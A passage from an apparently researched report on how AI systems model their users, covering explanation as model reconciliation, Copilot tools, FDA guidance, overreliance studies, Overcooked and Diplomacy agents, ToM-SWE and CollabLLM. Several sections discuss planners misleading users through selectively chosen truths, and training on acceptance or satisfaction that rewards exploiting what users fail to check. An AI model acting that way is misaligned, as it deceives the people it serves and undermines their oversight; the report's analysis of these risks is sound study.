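However, none of this could influence the diagnosis. MYCIN solved each case before the tutorial began and gave GUIDON a record of the rules it had applied. GUIDON used the user model only to choose which parts of that record to discuss and how to discuss them. A reviewer could therefore check MYCIN's diagnosis without examining GUIDON.

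The separation did not last. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), Clancey recalls his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do for a student. The rules mixed medical facts with decisions about what to consider first, so a student could read them all without learning how to approach a case. Clancey and Letsinger therefore reorganised the medical knowledge itself in *NEOMYCIN*. They describe the new program as "a psychological model for doing diagnosis", which would help a tutor interpret students' behaviour. It represented how diagnosticians reason in general, so it was a human model but not a user model. The researchers built it into the technical core, the part of the product that makes the diagnosis, so that the system could teach.

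Kass and Finin (1988) complained in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* that most existing systems did not tailor their explanations to the user. They argued that good explanations required individual user models wherever users differed in their knowledge, goals or preferences.

### Explanation as model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) gave this argument a mathematical form in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They consider a system that plans a sequence of actions for a human observer. They define a *model* of the task as the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with each action's cost, effects and required conditions. The system has a model M_R (R for robot), and the human has a model M_H, which may differ from M_R.

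Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan that works. An explanation is called for when

C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H)

The plan π is optimal in the system's model, M_R, but the human's model, M_H, contains a better one. An explanation is a set of changes to M_H, each of which makes part of it match M_R. The explanation is *complete* if π is optimal in the changed model. A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest complete set of changes.

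Suppose a planner designs a synthesis that uses the same reagent in two reactions. Preparing a batch of the reagent takes 2 hours, whatever its size, and each reaction takes 3. The planner proposes preparing a fresh batch before each reaction, which takes 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 10 hours. This looks wasteful to a chemist who would prepare one large batch and use it twice, in 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 hours. She doesn't know that the reagent decomposes within an hour. In M_R, none of it is left for the second reaction, so her plan fails and 10 hours is the best possible. In M_H, the leftover reagent is still good, so the planner's route wastes 2 hours.

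The minimally complete explanation makes one change to M_H, adding the fact that the reagent decomposes during the first reaction. Her 8-hour plan then fails in her own model too, and the 10-hour plan becomes optimal. The explanation can omit other differences between the models. For example, she may not know that both reactions need a nitrogen atmosphere, but if the nitrogen adds no time, learning this would not change which plan she prefers.

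Suppose a colleague knows that the reagent is unstable but thinks the laboratory's freezer is working. He would plan to freeze the leftover reagent, which takes half an hour, and finish in 8.5 hours. He already knows that the reagent decomposes, so he needs to hear that the freezer is broken, which we assume the first chemist knew. The planner's route is the same in both cases, but the shortest adequate explanations have nothing in common.

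This is why a short explanation requires an estimate of M_H. Without one, the planner can list every fact that its choice depends on, including the reagent's lifetime, the broken freezer, the lack of a chemical stabiliser, and the time each step takes. Both chemists could use the list, but each would have to search it for the fact they were missing. The planner also couldn't tell when its plan would look strange enough to need explaining.

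Chakraborti and colleagues measured how much shorter explanations can be when the system has M_H. They took three standard planning domains, created artificial human models by randomly deleting parts of the system's model, and searched for minimally complete explanations of four plans in each domain. In two domains, where the models differed in ten places, the explanations needed only one to three changes. In the third, where the models differed in only five places, the explanations needed four or five. The search could also be slow, taking 18 seconds on one problem with three differences between the models and nearly two hours with ten.

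No people took part in these experiments, and the researchers made two generous assumptions. They gave the system M_H instead of making it learn M_H from behaviour, and they assumed the human can work out the best plan in her own model as well as the system can. Even a system with a perfect M_H may pick the wrong explanation, since there can be several of the same minimal size. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a study in which users valued theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

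A plan that made sense to the human after a short explanation may also stop making sense if she later learns something else that is true. Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer kind of explanation that remains valid after any further corrections to her model. In the first domain, these explanations needed three to five changes, compared with two or three for minimally complete explanations.

The system also searches for changes that make its plan look best to the human, which is uncomfortably close to searching for whatever will make her approve. The explanation stays honest because every change must agree with M_R. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that without this requirement, a planner could deceive the human with explanations that are false according to M_R.

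A planner that says only true things can still mislead. Suppose the freezer works, but the first chemist believes it is broken. If the planner tells her only that the reagent decomposes, she will accept the 10-hour plan, although an 8.5-hour plan exists. The formal definition excludes this case because it covers only plans that are optimal in M_R. But a system trained on whether users accept its plans would not have this restriction, and a better estimate of M_H would make it easier for the system to choose which truths to leave out.

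M_H may also involve more than the user's beliefs about chemistry. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later restatement of the theory, the relevant model is the human's estimate of the robot's own model. To explain itself well, the system then has to represent what its user thinks about it.

### The explanation field in GitHub's command-line tool

Commercial products rarely contain anything so formal. A more typical case is Copilot for CLI, a GitHub tool that turns plain-language requests into shell commands, the terse typed instructions programmers use to control a computer. According to GitHub (2023), its researcher Johan Rosenkilde pitched the idea at a staff meeting in October 2022, and a colleague built the first prototype during the talk. GitHub's preview, released the following March, also explained each part of a command.

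The team added this explanation field as the product matured, but they had trouble getting the language model to write structured explanations that users could scan. By default, the model produced a long paragraph that might omit details users needed. Rosenkilde gives three reasons for adding the field: it helps developers learn shell scripting, lets them check that they have the right command, and shows whether the command will change files they didn't expect it to change.

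The last reason is the most relevant to safety. Suppose a developer asks for a command to delete old log files, and the one she receives deletes log files in the current folder and every folder inside it. A novice could easily miss this in the command but would probably notice it in an English description. The audit still isn't independent, because a language model writes both the command and the description and could misdescribe what the command does.

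GitHub's account is evidence that designers saw a use for explanations, though it is a company's description of its own product. It doesn't mention customers asking for explanations or describe any tailoring to the individual. The designers seem to have had in mind a general type of user who can't read every command fluently, and to have given everyone the same kind of breakdown. Later products, including the chat version of TxGemma, Google's family of models for drug development, offer explanation as part of open-ended conversation.

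GitHub's staff also found that presentation could change how people received the same content. In another experiment, a model wrote descriptions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. When the descriptions appeared as comments, developers worried that they would be wrong. The team then presented them as suggestions that developers could edit, and the feedback turned positive. Andrew Rice, who worked on the feature, says that the content was exactly the same. The change of attitude may have been reasonable, because developers could now correct mistakes, which they could not do with the comments, but it does not show that the descriptions were accurate.

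### What US regulators want clinicians to be able to review

In American medicine, the law gives developers another reason to provide explanations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Excluded software avoids the requirements for devices, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale.

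Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart monitor trace. It must work with the kind of medical information found in patient records and clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. Fourth, the developer must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

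The FDA recommends several ways of meeting this criterion, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the January document, gives in full. The software or its labelling should

- state its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- identify the medical information it needs, and how good that information has to be;
- describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies;
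- give relevant facts about the individual patient, and point out anything missing or unexpected in the input.

These are recommendations, and a developer may meet the criterion in another way. Software for patients or caregivers remains a device however good its explanations are. So does software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. According to the guidance, urgency also worsens *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. A commentary in the National Law Review warns that the FDA might consider many health care settings time-critical.

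One example in the guidance, which resembles MYCIN, is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would be a device that the FDA oversees. MYCIN could display its rules, but its work on meningitis would probably count as time-critical.

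The law therefore rewards explanation without requiring a detailed model of the user. Developers have to consider what their intended users can understand, and the FDA wants them to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader. In some cases they may have to test this with users. But they can do all of this at design time, for cardiologists or pharmacists as a group. The finished software displays facts about the patient but needs no information about the particular clinician using it.

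### Better decisions or more agreement

The guidance assumes that an explanation helps a clinician judge a recommendation for herself. Experiments cast doubt on this, but their results are easy to misread because explanations can raise a team's accuracy while making the human a worse reviewer.

Suppose a system chooses between two options and is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, its user accepts 80 per cent of its correct recommendations and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. She gets the right answer in 72 of the 90 cases where the system is right and in 6 of the 10 where it is wrong, or 78 in total. Now suppose that explanations raise these acceptance rates to 95 and 85 per cent. She then gets 85.5 and 1.5 cases right on average, or 87 in total. Her total is higher, but she now catches only one or two of the system's ten mistakes, down from six. She would get 90 answers right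 if she accepted every recommendation without looking.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only where the system alone was more accurate than both the human and the team. They therefore used systems about as accurate as their participants. Participants classified two sets of product reviews as positive or negative and answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. In some conditions, people helped by the system were more accurate than either the people or the system alone. Adding explanations did not increase this gain, but it made participants more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

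Those systems predate today's chatbots, but a more recent experiment found a similar effect with language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Participants relied more on the model's answers, including wrong ones, when the answers came with explanations. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

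Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI in some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. How much participants overrelied on the system depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefits. If so, an explanation is most useful when checking it takes much less work than solving the problem.

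This gives some support to fitting explanations to users, since a chemist can check one relevant fact faster than twenty. But none of these three experiments compared tailored explanations with generic ones, and they measured reliance over short periods on ordinary tasks, not specialists' technical work. So the case that a user model improves joint decisions is still mostly theoretical, while there is direct evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. A developer who judges explanations by how often users accept the result could easily mistake this effect for better decisions.

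### Explanations that need no user model

Some explanations are easy for anyone to check. If a program reports that 8,051 is not prime, it can supply the factors 83 and 97, which anyone can multiply. Computer scientists call such evidence a *certificate*. A formal proof that passes a proof checker serves as a certificate for a theorem.

A certificate for one claim does not establish others. In the synthesis example, a program could verify that the planner's route reaches the goal according to M_R, but this would not show that the route is the cheapest or that M_R describes the freezer correctly. A valid proof also may not give a mathematician any insight into why the theorem is true. To understand why, she may want a simpler argument, and what counts as simple depends on what she already knows.

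Source links are useful where no proof exists. The practice of citing sources is old, and MYCIN stored its rule about burned patients with a written justification and a reference to a medical journal. GitHub added links to Copilot for Docs, a tool that answers questions about software documentation, because its answers were sometimes wrong. According to GitHub, developers didn't mind imperfect answers if the links made the answers easier to evaluate. This is a company's anecdote, but it fits the lower reliance on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues observed. Links don't help users who never open them or can't understand the source.

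A system can also let the user show what she has missed. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes this as an alternative to model reconciliation. The user asks why the plan doesn't do something else, and the system adds her alternative to the planning problem as a constraint. The chemist might ask, "Why not prepare one large batch?" The planner would look for a route with only one batch and report that none exists, because the reagent is gone before the second reaction. Her question shows where she disagrees with the plan, so the planner doesn't need to estimate M_H in advance. However, the method depends on her noticing that something looks odd and bothering to ask.

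Finally, a program can give everybody a short explanation and let them request more. Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype has a command for this that works without changing the expertise setting. MYCIN already had a similar control, which let users add a number to their "why" question to get a summary that combined several rules, but they seldom used it. Wallis and Shortliffe blame the need to specify the number, and they would have preferred a system that determined when a summary was appropriate.

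## Working with a person over many turns and sessions

A request or an explanation can be over in one exchange, but a joint project may take weeks. Each partner's best next step then depends on what the other will do and what she already knows. Suppose the engineer with the slow solver works on it alongside a coding agent. The agent could redesign the function that the rest of her program calls. The redesign saves her 8 hours if she then updates the rest of the program, but only 1 if she doesn't. Alternatively, the agent could speed up the function without changing how the program calls it, which saves 5 hours whatever she does. If p is the probability that she will do the update, the redesign is the better choice when

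8p + 1(1 − p) > 5

or when p is above 4/7, about 57 per cent.

If half of all developers would update their programs after the redesign and the agent can't tell whether this developer would, the redesign saves 4.5 hours on average, so the agent should choose the option that is certain to save 5. An agent that could tell would redesign the function only for developers who would update, saving 6.5 hours on average. Predicting what she would do therefore saves an average of 1.5 hours more. The agent also has to keep track of what she knows, because she can't update her program for a change she hasn't noticed. It could ask her each time, but a long project involves many such choices.

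*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) points out that expecting a human to play perfectly is safer in competition than in cooperation. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent can plan for the strongest possible reply, and any mistake by its opponent only helps the agent. In the paper's example, an agent that expects a reward of 3 gets 7 because the human errs. When both players share the reward, an agent that expects perfect play from its human partner aims for 8 but gets 1 if the human errs.

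### Overcooked with and without human data

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, and both earn the same reward for each delivery. Researchers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues compared this with practising with a model of a human player. They recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens, then used behaviour cloning, training a network on half of the recordings to predict a player's next action. A new agent then learned the game with the clone as its partner.

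Sixty people each played with one type of agent. Those paired with an agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher than those paired with a self-play agent or an agent trained in a group with other agents. The advantage appeared in three of the five kitchens, and in the other two the clone-trained agent roughly matched the best alternative. The self-play agents had developed rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

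An inaccurate human model can do harm, though. In simulation, Carroll and colleagues also gave a planning algorithm a cloned model of human behavior, then paired the planner with a partner that behaved slightly differently from that model. The planner got stuck in loops.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another explanation for their main result. A clone of human play is more erratic than a self-play agent, so practising with it exposes an agent to more varied situations, which might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, but two years later researchers at DeepMind obtained good partners from variety alone.

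In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call their method Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. A new agent then practised with all 96 versions, which had stopped learning, so it had to adapt to both beginners and experts, and to partners with different habits.

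In a study with 114 people, who each played with every type of agent, teams with the new agent delivered more soup than any others, including those whose agent had trained with a human clone. People also preferred the new agent as a partner. An agent trained without the earlier versions that served as beginners averaged 4.7 deliveries with a simulated human, compared with 10.6 for the agent trained with them.

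This is the main counterexample to the claim that working well with people requires data about people, but it is slightly weaker than it looks. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen for their human clones, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues did, and their clones performed worse than the 2019 ones in two of the five kitchens. More recordings might have produced a better rival. The new agent may also have formed a model of its human partner despite training without human data, because it had a memory and learned to adapt to its partner's skill and habits during play. The researchers analysed the agent's behaviour, which can't show whether it formed such a model.

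The method also requires a known, fixed reward, and Strouse and colleagues note that their agents don't infer what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how this can go wrong. In a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes, a person who dislikes onions might cook only tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play added onions to the pot despite its partner's tomatoes, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. All of its training partners had pursued the official reward, so it had no experience with partners who had their own preferences.

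### Diplomacy and human conventions

Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of practice partners. Diplomacy is such a game. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and often need each other's support. In the no-press version, they can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, where there is nobody to cooperate with. In the full game, an agent trained on human games did extremely badly among six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did badly among six agents trained on human games. They concluded that Diplomacy has several stable ways of playing, and that self-play had settled on one incompatible with how people play.

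A year later, much the same team added a human model. For *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), they trained a network to imitate human players and made the agent pay a penalty for departing from it. If π is the agent's policy (the probability it gives each move) and τ is the imitation network's, the agent maximises

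u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the expected reward, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If Q(a) is the expected reward for move a, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose a familiar move 90 per cent of the time and an alternative 10 per cent, and the alternative is worth 1 point more. With λ = 1, the odds of the familiar move are 9 × e⁻¹, or about 3.3 to 1, so the agent chooses it 77 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.25, the penalty is smaller, and the agent chooses the familiar move only 14 per cent of the time.

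The agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players' λ values come from a range, so that some stay close to ordinary human play and others mostly pursue reward. It chooses its own moves with a low λ. In effect, it predicts fairly human behaviour and looks for the best response to it. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one AI agent and six people, and no player knew the others' identities. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

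The two papers suggest that human data becomes more valuable as the number of possible conventions grows. Bakhtin and colleagues note that language is the extreme case. Agents that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not end up with English. A narrow system can avoid this problem by not talking with people, but a product that discusses its work with customers has to learn from people in some way.

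### A second agent that models the developer

A coding agent's goal is often uncertain, because its user may have stated only part of what she wants, or stated it several weeks ago. ToM-SWE, which Zhou and colleagues published in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, addresses this with two language-model agents. One writes and tests the code. The other does no coding and models the user's mental state, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind.

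The coding agent has two tools for communicating with the user-modelling agent. It uses the first to send a question and the history of the current session, and receives suggestions about what the user probably wants. It uses the second at the end of a session to have the user-modelling agent update its three-tier memory.

| Tier | What it stores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw sessions | Complete histories of past sessions | Every message and action |
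| 2. Session models | The user's intent, emotional states and preferences in each session | She wanted to move a database to new software without damaging the data |
| 3. Overall model | Patterns across sessions | A senior developer who likes brief answers and wants tests written first |

The user-modelling agent always has access to the overall model. When it receives a question, it can also search the other two tiers, by default up to three times before answering. On the report's five-step scale, the design combines a lasting profile (step 4) with estimates of what the user thinks and feels (step 5). Splitting the work between two agents keeps the user's long history from distracting the coding agent, and might also make the user model easier to inspect or remove.

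Zhou and colleagues first tested the pair on Ambiguous SWE-bench, the set of deliberately vague software issues. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the pair solved 63.4 per cent of the issues, compared with 51.9 per cent for the coding agent alone. A second opinion on what a vague issue means may have been enough to produce this improvement, which can't have come from knowing an individual's history because the benchmark includes no past sessions.

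To test the memory, the researchers built a second benchmark, called Stateful SWE-bench. They derived 15 developer profiles from 453 real sessions between developers and coding agents, recorded with consent. Each profile combines a communication style with coding preferences and comes with a history of 20 sessions. The researchers paired the profiles with 500 software issues, again stated vaguely. OpenAI's GPT-5 played a user with the given profile and answered the agent's questions.

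The pair solved 59.7 per cent of these tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, and the coding agent alone solved 18.1 per cent. (These figures appear in the paper's abstract and results section, but its introduction gives 57.4 and 13.5 per cent.) On a scale of 1 to 5, the simulated users' average satisfaction was 3.62 with the pair and 2.57 with the coding agent alone.

In another condition, the coding agent could search the past sessions itself, but it solved fewer tasks than the pair with each of the three models tested. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching lowered its success rate from 18.7 to 14.4 per cent. A single agent that handled both the coding and the user modelling solved about 27 per cent of the tasks in a trial of 100. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an agent has to turn raw history into explicit constraints, and that doing so while coding overloads it.

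The user-modelling agent is also cheap. With Claude Sonnet 4 in that role, it added an average of $0.17 to a session that cost $1.08. With GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, it added only $0.02, and the pair still solved 38 per cent of a sample of 100 tasks. If these results carry over to real users, cost will do little to discourage developers from adding user models.

### What the simulated developers can show

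Simulation lets researchers run the same task with and without a user model while keeping everything else the same. This would be hard with real developers, who are unlikely to behave identically each time they report the same fault to a different agent. The results show that an agent can extract useful information from a history that contains it, but not how often real users' histories contain what an agent needs, or how often real requests are this vague.

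Knowing a developer's preferences helps a surprising amount, given that the benchmark counts a task as solved if the code passes the original issue's tests. Those tests check whether the fault is gone, not whether the user likes the code's style. My best guess is that much of the improvement comes from learning how to question the simulated user.

Some profiles tell GPT-5 to answer only the first of several questions, in under 15 words, or to ignore any question that arrives after work has begun. An agent that has read the history can ask its most important question first, before it starts work. Without the history, it may get no useful answer and never learn what the fault was.

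If so, the benchmark rewards user modelling partly because it makes asking difficult. In the earlier example of an ambiguous request, a user model could at most save the trouble of asking a clarifying question. In this benchmark, a badly timed question can make the whole task fail. Few real developers would refuse to say what was wrong with their own program, though some are surely impatient.

The simulated users are probably also more consistent than real ones, because GPT-5 rewrote messages in the histories to match each profile and then played the same profile during the test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can know too much and comply too readily. They compared 30 of the simulator's satisfaction ratings with human judgements and found a correlation of 0.86, which supports the ratings but doesn't show that the simulated conversations were realistic.

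With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate of failed tasks that still received a high satisfaction score was 21.5 per cent for the pair and 8.8 per cent for the coding agent alone. Zhou and colleagues consider a higher rate better. They read 44 such cases and found that the simulated users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, and had not been misled about the outcome. Even so, satisfaction scores are a less reliable measure of whether the code works if an agent can raise them without fixing the fault.

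In a three-week field study, 17 professional developers, rather than simulated users, used the system for their own work. Across 209 sessions, the user-modelling agent made 174 suggestions, of which the developers accepted 74.1 per cent as they were and another 12.1 per cent after changes. The suggestions worked best when a request was moderately vague, and acceptance dropped significantly when it was extremely vague.

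The study had no control group, and the researchers collected no code for privacy reasons, so it can't show whether the suggestions improved anyone's work. Many developers would accept some of the suggestions from anyone, such as keeping edits small or adding a test for a new function. One participant said the system helped them write down rules that were already in previous conversations. Users could put rules like these in a settings file, but they would have to think of the rules themselves.

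### Training against a simulated user

ToM-SWE adds a user model to a finished language model, while *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) changes how developers train the language model. *CollabLLM* argues that standard training on human preferences teaches models to give the immediate reply that looks best, even when asking the user a question would lead to a better result several turns later.

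Their method scores a reply by what is likely to happen after it. Write h for the conversation so far, m for the model's reply, f for a possible continuation and g for the user's goal, which the model doesn't receive. The *multiturn-aware reward* is

MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, f | g)]

where E is an average over possible continuations. The score R for a whole conversation is approximately

task score − min(λ × length, 1) + rating

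The task score compares the final result with a reference solution, for example by running tests on a program. The middle term penalises long conversations by up to 1 point, and λ here sets how quickly the penalty grows. A language model gives the rating, from 0 to 1, for qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

Real people can't supply thousands of alternative continuations, so another language model plays the user. This *user simulator* receives the goal g and imitates the style of the user's earlier messages. In one of the paper's examples, the user requests a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, whereas CollabLLM first responds with a question about what the user wants.

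Suppose writing the code at once produces a correct program in one of four simulated continuations, with an average penalty of 0.5 and an average rating of 0.4. The reward for writing at once is 0.25 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.15. If asking first produces a correct program in three of four, with an average penalty of 0.3 and an average rating of 0.8, its reward is 0.75 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.25, so training makes the model more likely to ask.

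A model trained with CollabLLM may form a user model without anyone adding one, because the training rewards it for anticipating how the simulated user will respond. Training on approval may have the same effect. The simulator is itself a human model, but developers need it only for training and can leave it out of the product.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In simulated conversations about coding problems, 9.3 per cent of the original model's programs passed their tests, compared with 13.0 per cent for one version of CollabLLM and 11.0 per cent when the original model was simply told to ask questions. On difficult mathematics problems, the original model scored 11.0 per cent, that version of CollabLLM 16.5 per cent, and the original model with that instruction 12.5 per cent. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification of 53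 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent for the original model, but it also asked some needless questions, answering 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent.

The researchers then had 201 people each write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the assistants. Participants judged the quality of their own documents. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM increased average satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. For coding and mathematics, the evidence comes only from simulated users.

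A later experiment casts some doubt on training with simulators of this kind. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants against different simulated users. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model further trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

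In a study of similar writing tasks, 283 people compared assistants side by side. They preferred the assistant trained against the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, but preferred the one trained against the more realistic simulator to the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to role-playing models being too cooperative and predictable. Their assistants started from a smaller model than CollabLLM did and were trained on a different reward, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

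Using a larger model to play the user didn't significantly improve the resulting assistant, but using a larger model trained on real users' messages did. Developers who want assistants that work well with people therefore have a reason to build more accurate models of users and collect the conversations needed to train those models.

That reason may be weaker in technical work. On a benchmark of real requests, the realistic simulator produced a better assistant for creative writing and editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that problem-solving ability matters more where there is a correct answer. However, the benchmark supplies the conversation up to the user's last message and scores only the next reply, so an assistant that would have asked a useful question earlier gets no credit.

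### Whether teams outperform their better member

These studies mostly compare one assistant with another. A company deciding whether it needs a person and an AI system to work together at all might instead want to know whether the two achieve more together than either could alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI system alone (g = −0.23), but better than humans alone (g = 0.64). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Both results can hold for the same team, as in the earlier example of the user who got 87 of 100 cases right with explanations from a system that got 90 right.

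Results varied around this average. Teams outperformed both members when the human was the stronger one, but fell short of the AI system when it was stronger. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI that summarises the analysis, teams performed worse in decision tasks but better when creating content. Taken alone, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

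Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots. The same researchers have since built an automated system in which AI agents find new experiments and extract their results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports on 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better member working alone (g = −0.35).

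The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI system alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. But the pattern is the same as in 2024, even though the studies are different and the AI systems are much more capable.

Demand for joint work with AI systems might exceed its benefits, possibly in part because users are likely to compare working with a system to working without one. The system usually helps on that comparison, but users seldom find out how it would have done by itself. As AI systems improve, they will more often be stronger than the people they work with, and the 2024 analysis found losses from joint work in those cases.

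To measure how an AI system performs alone, experimenters have to give it a task complete enough to attempt and score. That leaves little room for the person's main contribution to much technical work, which is knowing what she wants, so such experiments don't show that technical users should simply hand over their work. Neither analysis compared systems that model their users with systems that don't, so neither shows whether better user models would close the gap.

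In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the human and the AI system handled different parts of the task, compared with both humans alone and the better of the two members. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this finding is exploratory and may reflect other features of the experiments. If it holds up, it favours designs with modest user models, because an agent that takes over a self-contained part of a project needs a clear statement of what that part should do but has less need to predict its partner's next move.

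## Training on what users accept and rate highly

ToM-SWE's designers gave it a user model, but a product can also acquire one without anyone deciding to add it. The developer logs how users react to the system's outputs and adjusts it so that they accept more of them. Over many rounds, this favours anything that makes acceptance more likely, including better work and information about what users like and what they fail to check.

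An *acceptance signal* is a record of whether users kept or rejected an output, or how they rated it, which developers use to measure or train a system. Code completion tools produce many of these signals. When a programmer using GitHub Copilot pauses, the tool displays a suggestion in grey text at her cursor. She accepts it by pressing a key or rejects it by continuing to type, and either response gives the developer a label without paying someone to annotate the suggestion.

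### Copilot's acceptance rate

A 2023 GitHub article about Copilot's early versions describes a team that tried to get users to accept and keep more suggestions. Copilot's language model continues whatever document it receives, so the team experimented with what to put in that document. They added the file's path, which usually showed the programming language and hinted at the file's purpose. Adding similar passages from other files the programmer had open raised the acceptance rate and the number of characters users kept. John Berryman, a researcher on the team, called it a huge lift.

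These changes needed no information about the programmer's tastes. She would have looked in the other files herself, and their contents help determine which completion is correct. A tool's acceptance rate can rise simply because its output is better.

Alireza Goudarzi, another GitHub researcher, said the greatest challenge was understanding why users accept or reject a suggestion, and that engineers couldn't troubleshoot this in the usual way. An acceptance shows only that the user pressed a key, which she may have done because the code was right, because it looked right, or because she wanted something to edit.

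Users' reactions can change greatly even when the text they are shown stays the same. Developers disliked GitHub's pull-request summaries as comments but welcomed the same text as editable suggestions. GitHub's Andrew Rice concluded that presentation had mattered far more than content in making the feature work. If GitHub had been training a system on this feedback, the editable version would have earned a higher reward without being more accurate.

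### Predicting when a programmer will accept

Even a useless suggestion takes time to read, so a completion tool should sometimes show nothing. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when. Let V be the time a programmer spends checking a suggestion, L the time she waits for it, E the time she spends editing it if she accepts, and W the time she needs to write the code by hand. If p is the probability that she accepts, and a rejected suggestion leaves her with all of the writing still to do, the code takes her V + L + pE + (1 − p)W with the suggestion and W without it. Showing the suggestion saves time when

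p > (V + L) / (W − E)

For example, if a programmer spends 1 second waiting for a suggestion and 3 seconds checking it, and would need 20 seconds to write the code herself or 4 to edit the suggestion, the threshold is (1 + 3)/(20 − 4), or 25 per cent.

The real goal is to save programmers time, but the researchers could hardly predict how long a programmer would spend checking a suggestion, and they expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. They could predict p, the probability that the programmer would accept the suggestion, so they built their method on that. They chose acceptance partly because it was the easiest quantity to measure.

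The researchers' data came from two weeks of Python programming by 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, who accepted about a fifth of some 169,000 suggestions. They trained a statistical model on features of the code, the suggestion and the programmer's recent actions. When given one accepted and one rejected suggestion from people outside its training data, the model ranked the accepted one higher 78 per cent of the time. Training on the same people's other sessions, with a label identifying each person, raised this only to 79.5 per cent, so knowing who the programmer was added little.

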